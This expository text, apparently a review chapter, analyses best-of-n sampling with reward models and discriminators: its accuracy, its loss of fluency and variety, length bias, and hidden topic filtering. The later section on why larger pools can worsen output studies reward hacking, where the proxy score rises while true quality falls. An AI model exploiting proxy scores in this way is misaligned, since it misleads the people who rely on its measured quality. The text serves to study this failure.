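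Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, write the success rate S_n as a sum over the number of correct answers k in the pool:

S_n = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) · A(k)

The product of the first three factors is the chance that the pool holds exactly k correct answers, and A(k) is the chance that the selector then picks one of them. For a perfect selector, A(k) is 1 whenever k is at least 1, and the sum reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For random choice, A(k) is k/n and the sum is just p, so extra draws do not help. The failure rate falls exponentially with n under a perfect selector, but Yano's team shows that it may fall only as a power of n under an imperfect one, even in favourable cases.

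When an attribute is rare, even an accurate discriminator can fail to rank a good text first, because the few good texts compete with so many bad ones. Suppose a pool has one good text and 298 bad ones, and each bad text has an independent 1% chance of scoring higher than the good one. The discriminator gets 99% of these pairwise comparisons right, which is accurate by most standards, but the probability that the good text ranks first is only 0.99²⁹⁸, or about 5%.

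*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect discriminators to improve selection. Weaver turns each discriminator's scores into yes-or-no votes and drops the least useful discriminators. It then estimates the reliability of the rest from how often their votes agree, using a small labelled sample to estimate the base rate of correct answers. The discriminators differed enough in reliability that a weighted combination, given full access to the correct labels, beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, 14.5 points higher than taking a single answer from the generator.

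### Raising the base rate instead

A developer facing a low base rate can also change the prompt or the generator. The problem is smaller today than it was with GPT-2, because GPT-2 only continued text and could not take a request. Dathathri and colleagues also tested CTRL, a model trained on text with labels such as "Politics" or a review's star rating. With the right label in the prompt, a single sample from CTRL matched the topic 50.0% of the time and the sentiment 76.7% of the time, about as often as GPT-2 with steering and ranking. CTRL was nearly five times larger than this GPT-2, so its size may explain part of the result. CTRL also had no suitable label for the military or space.

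Users can ask current models for an attribute in ordinary language, and the high success rate of individual instructions in Harada's tests suggests that this is often enough for a simple attribute, without a pool of samples to rank. For several attributes, *SWE-IF* found that models followed more instructions when they received them over several turns and revised their code each time. Asking for correctness helps less, since the model usually attempts a correct answer anyway.

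A stronger generator helps when correct answers are rare. Bay and Yearick analysed Brown's samples and found that moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 raised single-answer accuracy on MATH from 27% to 48%. With 10,000 samples, both models reached 98%. The larger model therefore did little to raise the ceiling, but it made correct answers far more common in a pool of ordinary size. On grade-school problems, majority-voting accuracy rose from 87% to 97%. Post-training can have a similar effect. Saad-Falcon's team reports average single-answer scores of 69.0% for GPT-4o and 86.7% for o3-mini, OpenAI's later reasoning model. Weaver reached about the same score as o3-mini, 87.7%, with many samples from an older kind of generator.

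Stronger generators also cost more per draw. When successes are rare, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is close to n · p, so the best choice is the generator with the highest base rate per dollar. Brown and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved more MATH problems than the 70-billion one, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite, at 2024 prices, five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. This counts a bug as solved if any attempt passed the tests, so it assumes a reliable check.

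Chen and colleagues found that a generator that gives better single answers does not necessarily produce a better pool of samples. Improving the pool also doesn't guarantee that the selector will choose a better answer. In the geometry experiments, a 14-billion-parameter generator raised pass@16 by 2.8 points, but the learned selector's accuracy rose by only 0.6 points (confidence interval −1.4 to 2.5).

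## What selection costs in fluency and variety

Best-of-n returns only text that the generator produced, but it returns some texts much more often than the generator would alone. This has little effect on how well each answer reads, but it can make answers to the same prompt far more alike.

### How far the output moves

The chance that best-of-n returns a text x is F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ, as derived earlier. This expression simplifies when no two texts tie and every single text is very improbable. Let u be the rank of x, the share of the generator's texts that score below it. Then F⁻(x) is u, F(x) is u + p(x), and for small p(x) the difference is approximately

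p_n(x) ≈ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · p(x)

Selecting the highest-scoring of n samples multiplies the probability of each text by n · uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the model's samples that score below that text (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*). With 16 samples, this factor is almost 16 for the highest-scoring texts, about 1 for a text that scores above 83% of samples, and 1/2,048 for a text at the median.

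The KL divergence from the generator to best-of-n is the average logarithm of this factor over the texts that best-of-n returns, which is ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u]. The rank of a returned text has density n · uⁿ⁻¹ between 0 and 1, and integrating ln u against that density gives −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Pool size n | KL divergence | Hard filter with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | keeps the top 53% of texts |
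| 16 | 1.84 nats | keeps the top 16% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | keeps the top 2.7% |

The last column uses the fact that a filter keeping a share s of the generator's texts has a KL divergence of −ln s.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a generator has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as the pool grows. The formula also overestimates the divergence for the hotel generator, whose best output has a probability of 20%. Selection can multiply that probability by at most five, so the limit is ln 5, or 1.61. For a pool of 20, the true value is 1.54 and the formula gives 2.05.

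The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely text. If no text has a probability above one in a million, the error for a pool of 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore almost exact for long, open-ended replies, but poor for one-word answers.

### Why the text usually stays fluent

Selection can reduce fluency only by favouring the generator's own bad samples, and the pool's size limits how often this can happen. If one sample in 1,000 is garbled, a pool of 16 contains a garbled sample 1.6% of the time, so best-of-16 returns one at most 1.6% of the time, even if the discriminator always ranks garbled text highest. For a pool of 100, the limit is 9.5%.

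The shift is also small per token. In a reply of 100 tokens, 1.84 nats is 0.018 nats per token. A shift of 0.1 nats per token would need 10 nats in total, and a pool of about 60,000 samples. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove a related result for a simplified generator whose score is a sum over tokens. As texts get longer, best-of-n approaches the distribution with the highest average score for a given KL divergence per token, but only if n grows exponentially with their length.

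Gui and colleagues calculated the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence from the original model, where the win rate is the chance that an output scores above a single ordinary sample. Best-of-n always comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate possible at the same divergence. However, the win rate is based on the discriminator's scores, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee that people would prefer the output.

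Human ratings of fluency support the argument, at least for small pools. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a 1.4-billion-parameter model continue passages from the web. The system drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. At least three annotators rated each of 300 texts per method. Comprehensibility and grammar each averaged 0.98 out of 1 with and without the filter. Consistency with the prompt averaged 0.93 with the filter and 0.92 without it.

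### How variety collapses

A generator might answer a request in five styles, each 20% of the time, and a discriminator might always rank those styles in the same order.

| | One sample | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked style | 20% | 59% | 97% |
| Second style | 20% | 28% | 3% |
| Other three together | 60% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Chance that two answers share a style | 20% | 44% | 95% |

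The first row is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Each answer may be excellent, and the loss of variety appears only across many answers, for example when a thousand students ask for help with the same essay.

Selection can reduce fluency and variety even when the KL divergence is low. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that selection can raise the average score by at most the maximum score times √(KL/2). The same inequality limits how much the frequency of any property can change, but it rules out very little, since it allows a change of 56 percentage points for a pool of four and 96 for a pool of 16. The largest changes that best-of-n can produce are somewhat smaller, from 37% to 84% with a pool of four and from 17% to 95% with a pool of 16.

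Training on preferences has a similar effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty greatly over-represents the majority's preference. The optimal trained model multiplies the probability of each text by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a generator uses two words equally often and 60% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model their rewards differ by ln 1.5, so with β = 0.1 the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1, and the model picks the first word 98% of the time. With the same rewards, best-of-4 picks it 94% of the time and best-of-16 more than 99.99%, so the 40% of people who prefer the second word would almost never see it.

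Some of this loss may be avoidable, at least in training. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports that training for as much variety as possible, subject to a minimum quality, beat ordinary preference training on both measures in every setting tested.

Selection doesn't change variety where the discriminator's scores don't consistently favour one kind of output. If the scores are unrelated to style, each of the five styles keeps its 20% share. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) argues that best-of-n output should likewise stay more random from run to run on hard questions, because the generator produces few correct answers and the reward model is poor at identifying them. A system could therefore write every story in the same style and still give different answers to the same hard maths problem.

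### How a filter can remove a subject almost unnoticed

Developers often check a modified generator by measuring its loss per token on real documents. Welbl and colleagues show that this check can miss the removal of an entire topic.

Their proof concerns a filter that accepts every text its classifier approves and accepts the others with a small probability ε, so that the program cannot loop forever. The filtered system produces a document x with probability p(x) · c(x) / Z. Here c(x) is the probability of accepting x, and Z is the average acceptance rate over all the generator's texts. Since c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, the new probability is at least ε · p(x). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the document's length of N tokens gives

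loss per token with the filter ≤ loss per token without it + (−ln ε) / N

The bound depends on the lowest acceptance probability that any text gets. The average acceptance rate can be much higher.

Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the system would practically never write about them. Yet −ln ε is only 18.4, so the loss on a 500-token article about an actress would rise by at most 0.037 per token, or 1.5% of the unfiltered model's loss of about 2.4. Replacing the unfiltered model with one less than a third of its size raises the loss by 0.25. The filter's effect looks negligible because it reduces the document's probability only once, and the per-token loss spreads that reduction over the whole document.

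Best-of-n has no fixed ε, because the factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ falls to zero for the lowest-scoring text. Dividing the loss by length still hides the effect of selection in the same way. With a pool of 16, a document of median rank becomes 2,048 times less likely, but if it has 500 tokens, its loss rises by only 0.015 per token.

Welbl and colleagues also estimated the increase for best-of-4 on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about four American ethnic groups. It was at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token for every group. Under the bound, even a badly biased classifier could produce figures this small and similar, so they are not evidence that bias is absent, although a large increase would be evidence of bias. Counting how often each subject appears in the system's output is a more direct test.

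### Temperature widens the pool but lowers the average

Raising the sampling temperature can restore variety, but it makes the average candidate worse. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) reports that samples at high temperature often contain tokens that do not belong to natural language.

Whether a wider spread of scores makes up for a lower average depends on n, the number of candidates. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected top score is the average plus the standard deviation times a constant, which is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. The table gives a hypothetical example in which raising the temperature lowers the average score from 6.0 to 5.5 and raises the standard deviation from 1.0 to 1.4.

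| | One sample | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Higher temperature | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The higher temperature scores worse with a small pool but better with a large one. These scores come from the discriminator, though, and in Chow's tests lower temperatures generally worked better with a learned discriminator.

Raising the temperature also adds less variety to the output than to the pool. If it reduces the top-ranked style from 20% of samples to 18%, best-of-16 still returns that style 96% of the time. Even if the style fell to 10% of samples, it would make up 81% of the output.

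### Longer answers and other side effects

Selection also changes any property that correlates with the score. If the score and the property are both normally distributed, best-of-n shifts the property by the correlation times the constants above, in standard deviations.

Length is the best-known case. *PIKA* (2025) analysed a reward model's choices among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average. The model preferred the longest response for 30.8% of prompts, where chance would give 20%, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems fair. But even this modest correlation would make the output of best-of-16 about half a standard deviation longer than an ordinary sample, and that of best-of-256 almost 0.9. (The correlation covers all prompts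 together, so it may be different within a single pool.)

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) drew pools of up to 256 answers to chat prompts from two small generators. They selected answers from each pool with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, then again with an edited version of that model. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of internal values, and the edit changes the weights to reduce the influence of attributes such as length and flattery. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the selected answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore length and style, and separately judged whether each was needlessly long.

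| Generator and pool | Words: original → edited | Needlessly long | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, n = 16 | 246 → 221 | 65% → 55% | 4.84 → 4.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, n = 256 | 265 → 228 | 65% → 59% | 4.96 → 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, n = 16 | 263 → 225 | 70% → 57% | 4.16 → 4.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, n = 256 | 267 → 225 | 74% → 62% | 4.43 → 4.49 |

Answers selected with the original model were 25 to 42 words longer and no better. The pools were identical, so the difference in length comes entirely from the scorer. Making the pool sixteen times larger added only 19 words for one generator and 4 for the other. The comparison does not include unselected answers from the same test, so it does not measure the total effect of selection on length.

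Training with the same reward model lengthened answers more, at least for Qwen. Its average answer grew from 274 words to 331 (21%), compared with 285 after training with the edited model. Gui and colleagues saw an even larger difference with a 2.8-billion-parameter generator. Best-of-8 barely changed the length of its answers, while models trained directly on preference pairs almost doubled it at a similar win rate. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change, so KL divergence is a poor substitute for measuring the properties that users notice.

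Entirely removing the preference for length would also be a mistake, because longer answers may contain more useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites evidence that existing corrections often overshoot and hurt performance.

### Ranking compared with token-level steering

Token-level steering changes the generator's activations or next-token probabilities as it writes, so it can produce word sequences that the unmodified generator would almost never write. *BEAMR* (Landsman, Chen and Zaidi, 2022) compares several such methods with a form of ranking. Its system, BeamR, searches for several likely short continuations, weights them by likelihood and sentiment, samples one according to those weights, and repeats. It ranks short segments instead of finished texts. Each method generated 25 continuations per prompt, and perplexity was computed with GPT2-XL, a larger version of the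 generator. The table shows the results for positive sentiment, with the success rate on neutral prompts.

| Method | Positive | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.0% | 29.0 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Plug and Play (steering) | 52.7% | 135.6 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GeDi (steering) | 85.6% | 55.2 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| DExperts (steering) | 94.8% | 47.6 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
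| BeamR (ranking) | 95.3% | 19.6 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

BeamR matched the best steering method on sentiment with less than half the perplexity. But when steering positive prompts toward negative text, it left 73% of continuations positive, against 38% for DExperts, probably because GPT-2 seldom continues a positive opening with negative words.

Human judges saw smaller differences in fluency than you would expect from the perplexities. They rated BeamR more fluent than all three steering methods for negative text, but about equal to them for positive text, even though the Plug and Play system had seven times BeamR's perplexity. They rated BeamR no more fluent than unsteered GPT-2. The study covered only 20 prompts per task, so it could have missed modest differences.

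Steering does not always reduce fluency. Welbl and colleagues used the Plug and Play method to reduce toxicity, and annotators found the steered text as grammatical and comprehensible as the unmodified model's. Steering did reduce fluency in Dathathri's sentiment test. Most ordinary text is already non-toxic, so avoiding toxicity probably requires less steering than producing strong sentiment.

### Where perplexity and distinct-n mislead

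Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to the scoring model, and predictable text isn't necessarily fluent. BeamR's low perplexity comes partly from its search for likely phrases. When Landsman and colleagues replaced its generator with one fine-tuned on positive text, perplexity rose to 51.4, which they attribute to the different kind of language the new generator produced. Perplexity also doesn't always rise when fluency falls. In Dathathri's sentiment test, steering lowered the fluency ratings, but perplexity stayed at about 42.

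Length affects perplexity too. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) scored reasoning texts from four models and found that the average log-probability per token rose with response length. A selection rule that favours long answers could therefore lower perplexity without making the writing better.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of sequences, so it tends to fall as texts get longer and common words recur. If ten answers contain 1,000 words in total, 400 of them different, their distinct-1 score is 0.40. If the answers double in length and the number of different words rises to 600, the score drops to 0.30, although the answers may differ from each other as much as before. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) therefore also uses a version that corrects for length.

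Odd text can raise distinct-n scores. The Plug and Play system had the highest distinct-1 and distinct-2 scores in the table and by far the worst perplexity. The scores can also stay nearly the same while the text changes a great deal. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compared texts from the start of a self-training process with texts from nine generations later. At temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off, distinct-2 and distinct-3 changed by less than 0.024, in no consistent direction, while a perplexity-based measure became 3.8 times worse.

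Distinct-n's main weakness as a measure of variety in best-of-n answers is that it can miss a loss of variety in style or meaning, as it did in Karouzos's tests of post-trained models. Labelling each answer's style would reveal the loss of variety in style, since about 97 of every 100 answers from best-of-16 would have the same label.

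## Why a larger pool can give a worse output

Adding candidates to a pool can never lower the top score, but it can lower the quality of the top-scoring text. The score is only a proxy for true quality, as judged by people or measured by an exact check. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. This requires no intent and can happen even when the generator and discriminator are both fixed.

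### The winner's curse

Suppose several companies bid for an oil field, each relying on its own estimate of how much oil is there. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest bid usually comes from a company that guessed too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because it is overrated, and usually both contribute.

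In the simplest case, a text's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a text with score s:

E[quality | score = s] = s · V_q / (V_q + V_e)

V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the error. If the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error, the fraction is 1/1.25, so a text's true quality is on average 80% of its score. The table shows the averages for the text that best-of-n returns.

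| Pool size | Score | True quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

The overestimate triples as the pool grows from 4 samples to 1,000, but true quality rises too. With this kind of error, a large pool still gives a better output than a small one, though the output is not as good as its score indicates.

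True quality can fall only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring texts are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. This can happen if a few texts get scores that are far too high for reasons unrelated to their quality. A large pool will probably contain one of these texts, and best-of-n will return it even though it is only average. It can also happen if the discriminator has learned a rule that fails at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep raising the score for length beyond the point where extra words help.

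A larger pool can give a worse output even when the discriminator misranks only the highest-scoring responses. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and defined true quality as equal to the discriminator's score, except in the top few percent, where quality fell as the score rose. Best-of-n first improved as the pool grew, then got worse. With only the top 5% reversed, a softer selection rule achieved about 10% more true quality than best-of-n once the pool reached about 50 responses.

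### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They used this gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and used them as discriminators. The generator was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, and the pools held up to 60,000 candidates.

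As the pool grew, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The team described the curve with a formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the generator:

gold score = d · (α − β · d)

The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Pool size | d | Gold score |
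|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because d grows only as the square root of the logarithm of n. In this example, a pool of 16 gives 90% of the possible gain, and a pool of 1,000 does little harm apart from using more compute.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for pools of up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with 60,000, and the formula predicted the outcome well, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. Reinforcement learning against the same discriminators also made the gold score rise and then fall, but over a much larger KL divergence from the original generator.

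Larger discriminators had a smaller β, so the gold scores of the responses they chose held up better under heavy selection. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, discriminators of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, did not help in the same way, because its responses started out better and gained less from selection, but their gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller generator's.

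Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, as the formula for the winner's curse shows. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that heavy selection returns texts unlike those in the discriminator's training data. Their set-up may make selection look safer than it is, because the gold model was itself a reward model. If it shared some of the smaller models' mistakes, it would overrate the same texts.

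### How much selection the training data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and measured the effect of training data more precisely. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their discriminators had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested each discriminator on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each M, they recorded the highest average gold score across all pool sizes.

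This peak grew slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M). Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest discriminator, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so that experiment alone is not enough to choose between the two, but tests with the larger discriminators favoured the square root. The pattern also held when the labels were noisy and about a third of them disagreed with the gold model's ranking.

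Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified model in which the qualities of different texts are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a selection method learns about quality only from M comparisons, its average gain in quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence from the generator, and p is the share of all possible texts that would suit a given prompt. When K is the smaller of the two terms, stronger selection can still help. Once K passes the other term, the data cannot support further gain, and more selection mainly risks exploiting the discriminator's errors. K is close to ln n for best-of-n, so a discriminator trained on more comparisons can support a larger pool. The model is pessimistic in assuming that a comparison provides no information about any other text, since real reward models generalise from one text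 to similar ones.

### When the best bad answer beats the best good one

It is easier to see how selection fails on tasks with right and wrong answers. In Yano and colleagues' analysis, best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. As the pool grows, both top scores move further into the upper tails of their distributions, so each group's average score matters less.

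The averages do matter at the start. Let p be the base rate of correct answers and q the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Two draws are both correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the discriminator picks it with probability q. The change in accuracy from one draw to two is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

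This is positive whenever q is above one half, so a discriminator that is right in more than half of such pairs is certain to help in a pool of two. But q alone is not enough to predict what happens in a pool of 1,000.

In a very large pool, the highest-scoring sample almost always comes from the group whose scores have the heavier upper tail. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed, that is the group with the larger standard deviation, or the one with the higher average if the standard deviations are equal. There are four possible patterns, depending on what happens in small pools and in very large ones.

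| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as the pool grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0% |

The third row shows reward hacking. The discriminator scores correct answers higher on average, but its scores for wrong answers vary more, so as the pool grows, the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually outscores every correct one.

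The top score among n draws from a normal distribution is roughly the average plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting the two groups' top scores equal gives the pool size at which wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp( (mean gap)² / (2 · (spread gap)²) )

The mean gap is the difference between the two averages, and the spread gap is the difference between the two standard deviations. With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, n* is about 23. If the spread gap shrinks to 0.25, n* rises to about 2,981. A small error in estimating the spreads can therefore change n* a hundredfold.

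The formula gives a rough scale for the trouble, and the best pool size may be quite different. To see this, suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Here n* is 23, but calculating the accuracy directly gives a peak at about eight candidates:

| Pool size | 1 | 2 | 8 | 23 | 100 | 1,000 |
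|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 61% | 67% | 65% | 56% | 37% |

An answer with a score of 2 has a 70% chance of being correct, but the chance drops to 48% for a score of 4 and to 22% for a score of 5. Only large pools regularly contain scores that high, which explains the peak.

Yano and colleagues then looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score the samples that Brown's team had published, which included 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score and incorrect answers had the wider spread.

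Many of these cases would cause no trouble at any realistic pool size. With one 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, correct answers to grade-school problems scored 4.2 on average with a variance of 1.9, and incorrect ones scored 1.1 with a variance of 5.3, which gives an n* of about 280. For a weaker generator on competition problems, the same reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers had such similar spreads that n* exceeds 10²⁰. These calculations are rough, since they use averages over many problems and real scores often fail a test for normality, but they explain how the condition can be so common and the harm so much rarer.

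With that reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% with 32 candidates to 37.3% with 8,192, but on the problems that the team classed as hacked, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a steady improvement and miss this decline.

### What "inevitable" means

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem for best-of-n under the heading "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". As n grows, average true quality either moves in only one direction or changes direction exactly once, according to the theorem.

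The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Replacing each score with its rank achieves this without changing which text best-of-n selects.
2. True quality is bounded and never negative.
3. Raising n shifts probability towards higher scores in a consistent way: for any two scores, a larger n increases the odds of returning the higher one. (The technical name is a strictly monotone likelihood ratio.)
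4. The relative change in a text's probability as n rises is larger for texts with higher scores.

Best-of-n meets the last two conditions. It returns a text of rank u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and a small increase in n changes this density in proportion to 1/n + ln u, which is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. For a pool of 16, this threshold is 0.94, so enlarging the pool slightly moves probability from the bottom 94% of texts to the top 6%. At the turning point, the quality gained from the top texts equals the quality lost from the others.

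The theorem as stated is too general because it allows any relationship between score and quality. Suppose the good texts are those ranked between the 50th and 90th percentiles, plus the top 0.01%, and all others are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good text with probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This probability is 40% for a single draw, rises to 60% for a pool of three, falls to 1% for 100, and rises again to almost 100% for 100,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. The normal example above meets this condition, since the chance that an answer is correct rises with the score to about 70% and then falls.

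Even where the theorem holds, all four patterns that Yano's team found can occur, including steady improvement. So "inevitable" does not mean that every discriminator will fail once the pool is large enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple counterexample, a discriminator that adds the same constant to every text's true quality. Its scores are all wrong but still rank the texts perfectly, so a larger pool never makes the output worse on average.

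The effect of pool size also varied in Khalaf's experiments with trained discriminators. The team trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Some discriminators improved the output up to a certain pool size and then made it worse. When a discriminator's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

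### Is best-of-n the best possible method?

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about whether another method could do better than ranking a pool of well-chosen size, given the same generator and discriminator.

Huang and colleagues judge a method by the average true quality of its output. They compare it with a better source of texts, the comparator, which serves as the target. The shortfall is the comparator's average quality minus the method's. Two quantities determine how small it can be. One is the discriminator's mean squared error over the generator's texts:

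ε² = E[(score − true quality)²]

The other is the coverage coefficient, which measures how far the comparator is from the generator:

C = average of (comparator's probability of a text) / (generator's probability of that text)

The average is over the comparator's texts. If the comparator is the generator restricted to good texts, each good text is 1/p times as likely under the comparator as under the generator, where p is the base rate, so C = 1/p.

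Huang's team proves that for any selection method, there are cases where the shortfall is at least ¼ · ε · √C, where ε is the typical error and C is the coverage coefficient. If quality is measured from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.02 and a coverage coefficient of 100 give a minimum shortfall of 0.05 in those cases.

For best-of-n, the team proves an upper limit on the shortfall. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is

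C/n + ε · √n

The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because the pool is more likely to contain a text as good as the comparator's. The second term grows because a larger pool can make selection more likely to pick a text that the discriminator overrates. Suppose the discriminator overrates one text in 100 by 0.2 and scores all the others correctly. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, so ε is only 0.02. But a pool of 100 contains at least one overrated text 63% of the time, and if these texts get the top scores, the selected text usually has an error of 0.2, or ε · √100.

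The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). The lower limit for all methods is proportional to ε. For an error ε of 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large. Huang's team proves that in some cases best-of-n has a shortfall this large at every pool size, and that a more cautious selection rule can reach the lower limit.

These bad cases occur only when the comparator strongly favours a few texts that the generator rarely produces. Suppose 1% of the comparator's output consists of texts that make up only a millionth of the generator's. Those texts are 10,000 times as likely under the comparator, but the coverage coefficient is only about 101 because it is an average. If the largest ratio is also small, which Huang's team calls uniform coverage, a well-tuned best-of-n matches the lower limit up to a logarithmic factor.

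Sriraman and Block instead judge a method by its win rate against single ordinary samples, and the discriminator by its pairwise error, the share of random pairs that it ranks in the wrong order. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor.

Both results can hold because rare, exceptional texts have little effect on win rate. Suppose one text in 1,000 has a quality of 1 and the rest have a quality between 0 and 0.1. A method that misses the exceptional text and returns another from the top 1% loses at least 0.9 in quality. But its output beats about 99% of ordinary samples, so it loses at most about one percentage point in win rate. Huang's proof relies on such rare texts, and Sriraman and Block point out that they barely change the win rate.

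A discriminator's pairwise error, like best-of-n selection, depends only on the order of the scores. But a small pairwise error does not guarantee that the selected texts have high average quality, because the few pairs that the discriminator ranks wrongly may involve the texts that best-of-n selects.

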